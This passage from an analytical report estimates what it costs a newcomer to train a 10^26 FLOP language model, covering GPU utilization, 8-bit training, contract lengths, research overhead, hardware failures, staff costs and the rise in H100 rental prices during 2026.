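At the other extreme, *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes training Turkish legal models on a Spanish supercomputer, reports a median utilization of 18.7% for a model with four billion parameters and slightly over 20% for a smaller one. A 10^26 FLOP run at 18.7% would cost $255 million at $1.70 an hour. Small models often use large chips poorly because each step contains too little arithmetic to keep them busy, so a much larger model would probably get a different result. Still, the paper shows that H100s and a fast network don't guarantee 40% utilization.

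Some of the variation comes from how developers count attention. Zhao and colleagues report two utilization figures for DeepSeek-V3 on the same 2,048 chips: 43.7% if attention is counted between every pair of tokens, and 38.9% if it is counted only for the pairs the model needs, in which one token comes before the other. At $1.70 per GPU-hour, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $109 million at the higher utilization and $123 million at the lower. Published utilization figures are therefore comparable only if they count attention in the same way.

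### Training in 8-bit numbers

8-bit arithmetic doubles an H100's peak speed, but in measurements it cuts training costs by less than half, and for some kinds of model by almost nothing.

Large dense models benefit the most from 8-bit training. In Patel and Nishball's tests on Llama 3 405B, the chips reached about 43% of their 8-bit peak and 54% of their 16-bit peak. Since the 8-bit peak is twice as high, 8-bit training was about 1.6 times as fast and needed 37% fewer GPU-hours. If a newcomer reaching 40% of peak in 16-bit training saved the same share of GPU-hours by switching to 8-bit, then at $1.70 an hour the GPT-4-size run would cost $16 million and the 10^26 run $75 million.

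Small models gain less from 8-bit arithmetic. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that it shortened the training of models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters by 7% to 22%. Savings of that size would reduce the cost of the 10^26 FLOP run to between $93 million and $111 million.

Mixture-of-experts models have shown the lowest utilization on Hopper chips. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that Meta was training in 8-bit precision on 32,000 GPUs. If those were H100s, as seems likely, they ran at 20% of their 8-bit peak. An H100 reaches about the same speed, 396 trillion FLOP per second, in a 16-bit run at 40% utilization.

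DeepSeek reached a similar rate with V3, at 385 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 368 trillion for the same model on 1,024 H100s, even though the test avoided a common source of delay by forcing the model to spread its tokens evenly among the experts. In ordinary training, some experts get more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the rest sit idle until the busier ones finish.

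The table shows what the two runs would cost at $1.70 an hour if the chips kept up each of these speeds without interruption.

| Training run | Number format | Trillion FLOP per second per chip | GPT-4-size run | 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark on up to 2,304 H100s | 8-bit | 851 | $12 million | $55 million |
| Llama 3 405B, same benchmark | 16-bit | 534 | $19 million | $88 million |
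| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's run on 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 400 | $25 million | $118 million |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 32,000 GPUs | 8-bit | 390 | $25 million | $121 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2,048 H800s | 8-bit | 385 | $26 million | $123 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark on 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 368 | $27 million | $128 million |

The table may understate the saving from 8-bit arithmetic, because communication delays would probably have kept these mixture-of-experts runs below 40% if they had used 16-bit numbers. Even so, budgeting for a large saving from 8-bit training on H100s would be risky.

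The Hopper chips' design is also part of the cause. To limit rounding errors, developers divide the numbers into small blocks and give each block its own scaling factor. Zhao and colleagues explain that Hopper's fast multiplication units can't apply these factors, so the chip must repeatedly move partial results to its slower general-purpose units. Blackwell chips can apply them during the multiplication, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026).

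In the Megatron Core benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 1,048 trillion FLOP per second on a GB200 and 1,233 trillion on a GB300, both Blackwell chips. The GB200 was 2.85 times as fast as the H100, compared with 2.2 times on a dense Llama model in 2025. At the GB200's speed, a 10^26 FLOP run would take 26.5 million GB200-hours. The run would cost less on GB200s than on H100s rented at $1.70 an hour if GB200s rented for less than $4.84 an hour.

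Blackwell chips can also train in 4-bit numbers, which H100s don't support. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that its fastest 4-bit method processed twice as many tokens per second on GB200s as 16-bit training.

### Ninety days or a year

The totals so far assume that a customer pays only for the hours it uses. Under a contract with a minimum term, the length of the run matters as well:

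**contract cost = price × GPU-hours needed × (contract length ÷ length of the run)**

A developer who wants to finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about as long as GPT-4 took, needs 32,500 H100s. If the provider requires a one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour, the cluster costs $484 million, although the training uses only $119 million of GPU time. About 8,000 H100s could do the same work in a year for $119 million at the same rate.

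| Length of run | H100s for GPT-4-size run | One-year contract | H100s for 10^26 run | One-year contract | Cost per GPU-hour used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6,800 | $102 million | 32,500 | $484 million | $6.89 |
| 180 days | 3,400 | $51 million | 16,300 | $242 million | $3.45 |
| 365 days | 1,700 | $25 million | 8,000 | $119 million | $1.70 |

A company that took the 90-day option and left the chips idle afterward would pay $6.89 for each GPU-hour it used, close to the 2023 peak price and almost exactly what Amazon charged for an H100 on demand after its 2025 price cut. The company would also have to pay a deposit in advance. At the typical 25%, the deposit on the larger cluster would be $121 million, slightly more than the entire cost of the year-long run.

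Large training runs use clusters of this size. At Behemoth's speed, Meta's 32,000 GPUs would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of those ranges give 86 million GPU-hours, more than a 10^26 FLOP run would take.

#### Getting some of the money back

A renter who takes 32,500 chips for a year has 275 days left after a 90-day run, or about 215 million GPU-hours. Subletting those hours would recover about $21 million for every 10 cents charged per GPU-hour. If the renter sublet the whole cluster at half the original price, as happened in 2024 with chips rented at $4 and resold at $2, it would recover $182 million, reducing the cost of the training run to $302 million.

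The renter could have difficulty finding that many customers, since it would have at least 60 times as many chips as a typical reseller in Cheah's account. It would probably have to divide the cluster into small blocks, and so much extra capacity could push down the price.

The result depends heavily on how rental prices move during the run. SemiAnalysis reports that one-year contracts rose above $2 an hour by late January 2026. Suppose a company had signed at $1.70 in October, finished training in January and sublet every chip at $2 for the rest of the year. It would have recovered $429 million, reducing the cost of the training run to $55 million, less than half the cost of the slow version. Few people expected this price rise in October 2025, and a company that signs for four times the GPU time it needs also takes the risk that prices will fall before it can sublet the chips.

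A company with many users or another model to train could keep the chips in use itself. A newcomer often has neither, and is also the customer least able to afford the deposit.

A shorter contract would solve most of the problem. Renting 32,500 chips for 90 days at the on-demand prices of October 2025, $2.20 to $3.00 an hour, would have cost $154 million to $211 million, but blocks that large are rarely available on demand. At $1.70 an hour plus the 20% premium that San Francisco Compute charged for monthly rentals in 2023, the same run would cost $143 million. A newcomer that could rent at that price would do better to pay the premium than to sign for a year.

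#### What the faster run is worth

Under the one-year contract at $1.70, the 90-day run costs $365 million more than the year-long one before any resale, but it delivers the model nine months earlier, which can matter a great deal to a company with competitors. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, the rate that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues cite, it drops by almost two-thirds in nine months. A rival could then start much later and match the slow run at about a third of the computing cost, which might leave the slow run's model without paying customers.

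A run of about six months would be a reasonable compromise for many newcomers. For the 10^26 run, the contract would be $242 million, half the size of the 90-day contract, and the model would be ready only three months later. Extending the run from six months to a year saves another $123 million but delays the model by another six months. For a GPT-4-size run, the same extension saves only $26 million, so the case for paying to finish early is stronger.

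The slower run has some technical advantages, including higher utilization. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, utilization fell from 43% to 41%. Meta kept the number of tokens in each training step the same, so each group of chips had less work between exchanges of results. The year-long version of the 10^26 run would use about 8,000 chips, close to the smaller of Meta's two clusters.

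But any delay would push the year-long run past the end of its contract. At the 34.6% utilization that Meta achieved over its whole run, 8,000 chips would need about 14 months, two months longer than the contract. The developer would have to extend the contract at the market price at that time, or rent about 9,300 chips from the start, for $138 million. At the same utilization, the 90-day run would take 104 days, and the contract would already cover the extra two weeks.

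#### One large machine

The provider must connect all the chips as a single machine, so, as Cheah predicted, the hourly price may be higher than the lowest quotes, which are for small blocks of chips. Networking equipment accounts for only a small part of any such premium. Zhao and colleagues estimate that an ordinary network costs about $4,390 per GPU with two layers of switches, which can connect 2,048 GPUs, and about $7,500 per GPU with three layers, which can connect up to 65,536. Spread over five years of constant use, the difference is 7 cents per GPU-hour, or about $5 million for a 10^26 FLOP run.

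The rest of any premium would reflect the scarcity of large clusters and how well they work. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) compared providers charging the same price per GPU-hour and found that large training jobs cost 5% to 15% less in total at the better ones, mainly because of differences in reliability, setup and support. On a $119 million run, that would save roughly $6 million to $18 million. Even at the low end, a newcomer could pay the better provider up to about 8 cents more per GPU-hour and still spend less overall.

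## What a newcomer pays beyond the rental bill

At $2 an hour per GPU, renting the H100s for one 10^26 FLOP training run costs $140 million if the run goes to plan. A newcomer also has to pay for experiments, failed attempts, time lost to broken machines, and staff, which together can easily double the bill.

### Owning, renting and developing

The fullest public model of these costs comes from Cottier and colleagues, who estimate the cost of a model in three ways.

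Their ownership estimate charges a training run for the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar, so it keeps about 72% of its value after a year. For a run of a few months, this simplifies to:

**hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32**

The number of hours in a year is 8,760, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chips lose value. Each chip's value includes its share of the server and network. By this method, the final run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Buying all of GPT-4's hardware would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much as the run, because the run used only a small part of the hardware's useful life.

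For an H100 that costs $31,250, including its share of the server, storage and network, the formula gives $1.15 an hour. A 10^26 FLOP run would cost someone who owns the GPUs $81 million before electricity, compared with $140 million for someone renting them at $2 an hour.

The rental estimate is the same chip-hours multiplied by a cloud price, and it is usually much higher than the ownership estimate. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of training BLOOM at $1.99 million with rented chips and $0.8 million with owned chips. For Meta's OPT-175B, the figures are $1.5 million and $0.7 million. Rent covers the provider's buildings, maintenance staff, interest payments, idle chips and profit, which the ownership estimate leaves out. Listed cloud prices are also higher than the prices large customers negotiate.

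The researchers recommend the ownership method for frontier models, whose developers usually own their chips or have private deals. The rental method suits a newcomer better. Meta's recorded bill for OPT-175B was $1.98 million, nearly three times the ownership estimate. The ownership method also assumes that the chips will stay in use for the rest of their working lives, which a company with one model can't count on.

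"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" makes a third estimate that covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts, testing and staff. It applies this estimate to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and prices the hardware as if the developer owned it.

| Item | Average share of a final run's cost | Share of full development cost, four models |
|---|---|---|
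| AI chips | 44% | About 23–29% |
| Rest of the server | 29% | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff, including shares in the company | Not counted | 29–49% |

The chip range in the last column is the hardware total minus servers and networks. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors and partly because Google designs its own chips, which the researchers estimate cost it only about $5,000 each.

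GPT-4's hardware cost less than $40 million for the final run and $90 million for the whole project. If hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, as it did across the four models, developing GPT-4 cost $140 million to $190 million. These numbers are rough, since Cottier and colleagues consider their ownership estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs.

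### Experiments and abandoned runs

Before a large run, developers train smaller models to test which designs and data work. Some attempts fail, and some finished models are never released. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, with a median of 2.2 times.

Evidence on spending beyond the main training run is thin and mostly dates from 2020 to 2022. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the computing used for the main model. The true overhead is almost certainly higher, because that figure leaves out failures. The BLOOM project used 63% of its computing on models other than the largest one. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the main run.

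More recent spending figures suggest a higher ratio. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The largest of those runs, for GPT-4.5, cost about $390 million if we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, duration and hourly price. That is most of the money spent on final runs.

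The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The documents, which included a forecast for the last quarter, listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research expense spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, final runs would make up about 12% of the total, so this assumption has little effect on their share.

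Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of the companies' released models:

| Company | Period of spending | Share spent on final runs | Total for each $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
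| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The estimates for final runs have wide margins of error. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

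A company's ratio probably overstates what a single model needs. The totals include basic research, data for future models and projects unrelated to that year's models. They also measure dollars rather than computing, and experiments get less computing per dollar than final runs because machines sit idle between jobs. The ratio can also change quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, when it released GPT-5, whose final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's.

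Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its stock market filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the computing bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Half of the $8.945 billion would pay for more than 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour, but these figures don't separate spending on final runs from spending on experiments.

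A newcomer should be able to experiment less than OpenAI because it can copy published methods or train on the output of other companies' models. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's.

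Arcee AI, a newcomer, spent $20 million in six months on four models, including Trinity Large, which took 1.62 million B300 chip-hours to train. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that run cost about $6.5 million. Arcee had 30 people, according to VentureBeat, and at $330,000 each per year they would have cost about $5 million over the six months. That would leave $8.5 million for all other computing, data and storage, so Arcee's total computing cost would be at most 2.3 times the cost of the Trinity Large run.

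Arcee couldn't afford many mistakes. Its total capital was just under $50 million, according to VentureBeat, and the company told Interconnects, "We don't have infinite retries." Abandoning a 10^26 FLOP run halfway through would waste $70 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

### How much paid time do failures waste?

One broken chip can stop a whole training run, so developers regularly save a copy of the model and restart from the latest copy after a failure. The customer pays for the time spent finding the fault and restarting, and for repeating any work since the last save.

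During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused 78% of them. Faulty GPUs accounted for 30.1% of all interruptions and GPU memory failures for another 17.2%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Training also stopped 47 times for planned maintenance and updates.

Meta still spent more than 90% of those 54 days on useful training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the lost time would have cost at most about $4.2 million in rent. The average loss for each of the 466 stops was at most 17 minutes, or about $9,100 in rent.

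Keeping stops this short requires good software. Meta's engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times in the 54 days, and automatic systems handled the other failures. At the same failure rate per chip, a newcomer with 8,000 chips would have almost four unexpected interruptions a day. If each took two hours to fix, it would spend nearly a third of its rent on idle chips.

Failures also make fast runs more expensive than slow ones. The number of failures depends on total GPU-hours, which are about the same either way, but each failure stops more chips in a larger cluster. If Meta's failure rate and recovery times stayed the same, a cluster of 8,000 chips would lose up to 5% of its time and a cluster of 32,500 up to 20%.

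Recent results on large clusters are better than this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 unexpected ones in Meta's Llama 3 run. If each server held eight GPUs, each interruption wasted no more than eight minutes on average. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

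Faults that corrupt the arithmetic without stopping the machine are harder to handle. In the 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, and finding each cause took several hours to several days.

A reasonable allowance is 3% of paid time for an experienced team on a good cluster and 10% for a less experienced one. For the 10^26 run at $2 per GPU-hour, that adds $4 million to $16 million.

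### Data, storage and post-training

Data is the hardest of these costs to estimate. Cottier and colleagues leave training data purchases out of their model, although they think the cost could be significant. Arcee paid a specialist company, Datology, to work on the data for Trinity Large, using part of the $8.5 million left after staff and the main run. Data spending could range from very little for a developer that relies on free public text to much more for one that licenses books or news archives.

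Storage is cheap by comparison. The 17 trillion tokens that Arcee AI used for Trinity Large would take up about 70 terabytes at four bytes per token. A saved copy of a model the size of GPT-4 can take up 10.8 terabytes, so 100 copies would take up 1,080 terabytes. Even at an assumed $100 per terabyte per month, which is high for ordinary cloud storage, storing the tokens and all 100 copies for a year would cost about $1.4 million.

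The cost of post-training depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Arcee AI trained the preview version of Trinity Large to follow instructions with 20 billion tokens, about 0.1% of its pre-training total. Reasoning models need more. DeepSeek's published GPU-hours for R1 equal about 5% of those for V3, and Epoch AI assumed that post-training OpenAI's reasoning models took 1% to 30% of the computing used for the base model. For a 10^26 FLOP run at $2 per GPU-hour, that range would cost $1.4 million to $42 million. It would cost more if the chips ran less efficiently than in pre-training, as they usually do when a model learns by generating answers.

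A newcomer also pays for human work. After pre-training, Meta trained Llama 3 in six more rounds and collected new human ratings of its answers in each one.

### Salaries

Cottier and colleagues estimate that an AI researcher or engineer costs $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000, including taxes, benefits and shares in the company. Their pay data is from 2024 or earlier, so a newcomer hiring experienced people in 2026 may well have to pay more.

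The number of people is just as uncertain. The GPT-4 paper lists 284 contributors, but many worked on it only part of the time. If each spent 20% of a full-time job on it, which is the researchers' typical assumption, that equals 57 full-time people, who would cost $19 million a year at the median.

Company accounts show larger payrolls relative to computing. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of the year. Staff cost about 34 cents per dollar of research computing at MiniMax and 39 cents at Z.ai, although these payrolls include people who don't develop models.

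The academic estimates are compatible with these figures. In the four models that Cottier's team studied, staff cost 41 to 96 cents per dollar of hardware and energy. Renting costs about twice as much as owning, so a renter employing the same people would spend about 20 to 48 cents on staff per dollar of rent.

### A budget for 10^26 FLOP

The low case assumes that 3% of paid time goes to waste and that the whole project takes twice as much computing as the final run. The developers of OPT-175B reported the same ratio, which is slightly below the upper limit for Arcee. About 60 people work on the model for a year at $330,000 each. In the high case, failures waste 10% of paid time and the project takes 4.4 times as much computing as the final run, as at MiniMax. The staff is 200 people for 18 months, at $690,000 per person per year.

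| Item, with H100s at $2 an hour | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, including time lost to failures | $145 million | $156 million |
| Experiments, abandoned runs and post-training | $145 million | $531 million |
| Staff | $20 million | $207 million |
| Total | $310 million | $894 million |

The totals leave out purchased data, human ratings, offices and the cost of serving users. Spending could also exceed the high case. With OpenAI's 2024 ratio of computing to final runs, the computing alone would cost $1.6 billion. On the other hand, Arcee's run was less than a fiftieth of this size, and experiments may not grow in proportion to the final run.

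Rent makes up 94% of the low budget and 77% of the high one, so a change in the hourly price affects most of the total:

| Price per GPU-hour | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| $8.00, the 2023 peak | $1.18 billion | $2.95 billion |
| $2.98, one-year contracts in late 2023 | $451 million | $1.23 billion |
| $2.00 | $310 million | $894 million |
| $1.70, one-year contracts in October 2025 | $266 million | $791 million |

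Because salaries stay the same, the 43% fall in one-year contract prices cuts the low budget by 41% and the high budget by 36%. The high budget at the October 2025 price is still far larger than the low budget at the late 2023 price, so the number of experiments a newcomer needs affects its budget more than the fall in contract prices did.

A company can also waste less of a long rental by running experiments before a short final run. If it rents 32,500 H100s for a year to complete a 90-day run, it can use them for experiments during the first nine months. The project can then use four times as much computing as the final run needs, with almost no idle time. The company would still have to commit to the full year's rent before it knew whether the experiments would work.

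## 2026: H100 rents rise again

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. That added about $46 million to the cost of GPU time for a 10^26 FLOP run. Most of the increase came after January, when the middle of the firm's price range was still below $1.80.

New customers may have faced even higher prices. SemiAnalysis also writes that one-year contracts passed $2 by late January, rose 15 to 20% by the second half of February, and were heading for another rise of that size by the end of March. Two such rises from $2 would bring the price to at least $2.65, near the top of its March range. These figures may reflect new quotes, which can move before a monthly survey does.

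Many customers couldn't rent at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out, and most had no Hopper chips coming off contract. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single machines. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. On Amazon's spot market, they were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200.

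For the rest of the year, the public figures are mostly for shorter rentals. Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, publishes an index of completed rentals that put the H100 at $3.28 on September 7, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two other measures from mid-October. Silicon Data's H100 index was $3.08 in late November.

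| When | Type of price | H100 price per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August | Completed rentals, Ornn | $2.69 | 정 |
| September 7 | Completed rentals, Ornn | $3.28 | 정 |
| October 16 | Completed rentals at neoclouds | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 12–18 | Advertised on-demand, median | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
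| Late November | Silicon Data's index | $3.08 | Silicon Data |

On a like-for-like basis, H100 rents probably rose by about another 20% between March and September. The quoted prices rose 40%, from $2.35 to $3.28, but the first is a one-year price and the second is for short rentals. Ornn's research paper *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates that an H100 on a one-year term costs 86% of the one-month price. By that ratio, $3.28 corresponds to a one-year price of about $2.82.

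### Agents, video and open-weight models

SemiAnalysis considers AI agents the most visible source of the new demand. An agent works through a task in many steps and calls the model at each one, so it uses far more computing than a person asking a few questions. The firm's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Revenue is only indirect evidence of GPU use, but Anthropic could hardly serve that much new business without many more chips.

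Image and video generators such as Seedance and Nano Banana added to the demand because people make and refine many versions of a picture or clip. Open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 also added to it, and AI labs that had just raised money were looking for chips.

Higher rents did little to discourage these customers. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. The firm had used billions of tokens in a week, at about $5,000 per billion, and thought them well worth the money. The argument is strongest for companies whose staff use AI heavily. A startup training its first model has no such return and would have to stop renting much sooner, leaving the chips to customers who could pay more.

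Ornn's data on the A100 support the view that demand had grown. From March to September 2026, the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of them. The number in use therefore grew by about 37%, while spot prices rose by 20%. A supply shortage alone would have raised prices without increasing the number of chips in use.

The paper shows how open-weight models could have caused this, but doesn't establish that they did. On gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 5.1 billion active parameters, a million output tokens cost $0.12 in rent on a fully used A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. Work that can wait, such as long agent tasks or large batches of tests, can go to whichever chip is cheapest that day. The gap between the A100 and H100 is uncertain because their results come from different software setups. On an older dense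 model, Llama-2-70B, output cost slightly more on the A100 than on the H100.

For the H100, 정 offers a simpler explanation. Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell chips, or enough of the Rubin generation that follows them, took H100s instead. The prices are consistent with this. Ornn's index put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March and $6.75 on September 7. If a B200 does 2.2 times the work of an H100, the September price makes an H100 worth up to $3.07 an hour, slightly less than the $3.28 customers were paying. In March, the H200 had rented for almost twice its value by the same calculation, but by September Blackwell had become so expensive that about $3 for an H100 was reasonable.

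### Expensive memory and renewed leases

Supply was slow to respond, partly because memory had become more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading toward four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by considerably more than the extra memory cost them. Some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return no longer justified the purchase.

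A small increase in hardware prices could have had this effect. An extra $5,000 per GPU adds about 11 cents an hour to the cost of a chip that customers rent continuously for five years. The cheapest contracts of October 2025 had earned providers a profit of at most 3 cents an hour, so at those rents they would have lost money on new hardware. Providers charging $2.35 an hour could easily have absorbed the increase. Memory prices therefore do more to explain the shortage early in the year than to explain the high rents in September.

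The big labs also kept chips that would otherwise have returned to the market. In early 2026 they were renewing their H100 and H200 leases and renting on shorter terms than usual. Some H100 renewals ran to 2028. Smaller customers kept their on-demand machines even after price increases, because they might not have been able to get them back.

SemiAnalysis thinks neoclouds worsened the shortage by rushing to order hardware because they expected prices to rise. Buyers had done the same in 2023, and a surplus followed in 2024 when their orders arrived together.

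Providers used their stronger position to demand larger deposits and longer contracts, as well as higher hourly prices, and to choose starting dates that suited them. Smaller labs began signing contracts of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance, a prepayment that had been unusually large for contracts that long.

### What happened to the 2025 forecasts

On-demand prices at neoclouds for the A100, H100 and B200 had risen 15 to 20% since January when Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, spoke to theCUBE in *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. She recalled that in 2025 people had asked her why anyone needed a price index when computing would keep getting cheaper forever.

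The price of a one-year H100 contract fell by 43% in the two years to October 2025. In March 2026, it was 56% higher than the roughly $1.51 it would have reached if it had kept falling at the same rate.

Silicon Data's own forward curve did worse. A forward curve shows the prices currently expected on a series of future dates, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes this one as the industry's "collective expectation" of on-demand prices. Its November 2025 reading for the B200's rent a year later was $3.91 an hour. The actual figure was $7.21, 84% higher. Silicon Data didn't launch the curve until April 2026, so few outsiders could have relied on the November reading for their budgets.

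By April expectations had changed. Silicon Data found that long contracts were not necessarily cheaper than on-demand rentals, because some companies were willing to pay extra to be sure of having chips later. Ornn's estimates from August and September suggest that the usual discount for long commitments had returned:

| Chip | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 93% | 84% | 80% |
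| H100 | 86% | 68% | 60% |
| H200 | 80% | 51% | 44% |
| B200 | 98% | 69% | 54% |
| B300 | 81% | 61% | 54% |

Each figure is the hourly price for that term as a share of the one-month price. An H100 costs 68.2% of the one-month price on a three-year term and 59.8% on a five-year term, which implies an average of 47% for the last two years. If the one-month price were $3 an hour, those two years would cost about $1.41 an hour, more than four times the 32 cents an hour it costs to host the chip. Ornn's analysts produce these figures themselves, and nobody is obliged to trade at them.

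Prices in actual contracts fall even faster as contracts get longer. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-center companies earn per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave gets about $40 million a year per megawatt on deals of three to six months, while IREN, another GPU cloud company, gets just over $20 million on recent three-year contracts. Five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At roughly 480 Blackwell chips per megawatt, these figures come to about $9.50 per chip per hour for the shortest deals, $4.80 for three years and $2.30 to $4.40 for five. The conversion is rough because companies count megawatts differently, and some of the gap may reflect when each contract was signed.

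The forecasters of 2025 were wrong about 2026, but the discounts suggest that many in the market still expected rents to fall within five years. The mistake was expensive for owners who had signed long contracts at low rates because they feared Blackwell. The rise in rents also weakened Burry's argument about depreciation. A company that wrote off an H100 over three years from late 2023 would have valued it at almost nothing by September 2026, when the chip could rent for $3.28 an hour.

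In the spring, SemiAnalysis noted that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near their lowest prices of the past six to twelve months, even though rising rents should have increased those companies' profits. Investors still expected an oversupply of chips and too little difference between cloud providers. SemiAnalysis predicted that rents would keep rising, and they did until the autumn.

### Why the price indexes disagree

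The two measures that EconoTimes reported in October were 79 cents apart. The lower, $2.74, came from completed rentals at neoclouds and gave more weight to larger volumes. The higher, $3.53, was the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers, so a tiny cloud counted about as much as a large one. The measures also covered different periods, and EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly.

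| Index | What it measures | Rental terms |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers | One-year contracts |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Cloud and marketplace prices combined with surveys | Mixed |
| Ornn | Completed rentals | Short rentals |
| Silicon Data | Market rents | Mainly on-demand |
| Platts | Daily price assessments | On-demand and interruptible |

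SemiAnalysis objects to indexes based on posted prices because customers may not pay those prices and providers often change them only after the contract market has moved. A posted-price index can therefore miss the start of a shortage.

Prices from completed rentals avoid the first problem but leave out customers who couldn't find a chip. In early March, Ornn's B200 price was $2.31, though SemiAnalysis described customers competing that spring to pay $14 on Amazon. Both can be accurate if the cheaper chips were already taken. Prices for short rentals are also volatile. Ornn's H100 price rose from the mid-$2 range to above $3 within the 30 days before 정 wrote about it.

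A survey can cover the private deals that make up most of the market, but it depends on what participants choose to report. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against real transactions, including some it arranged.

An index's design can also make it lag the market. According to SemiAnalysis's methodology, its composite rejects any price that jumps by an implausible amount, and if a source misses an hour, it reuses that source's last accepted price for a limited time. These rules keep errors out in normal conditions, but they could also delay the index's response to a real jump during a shortage.

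S&P Global joined the competition on December 1 through its Platts business, which publishes prices for crude oil, natural gas and electricity. Platts now publishes 16 GPU prices a day, according to the Taiwanese news report *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, each for on-demand and interruptible use, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output. The token prices make comparison harder, because the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour depends on the model and the software. The new prices could become a standard only if cloud companies, their customers and traders all adopted them.

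The one-year survey is the best guide of the five for planning a large training run, but it is updated the least often, only once a month.

### Futures on GPU rents

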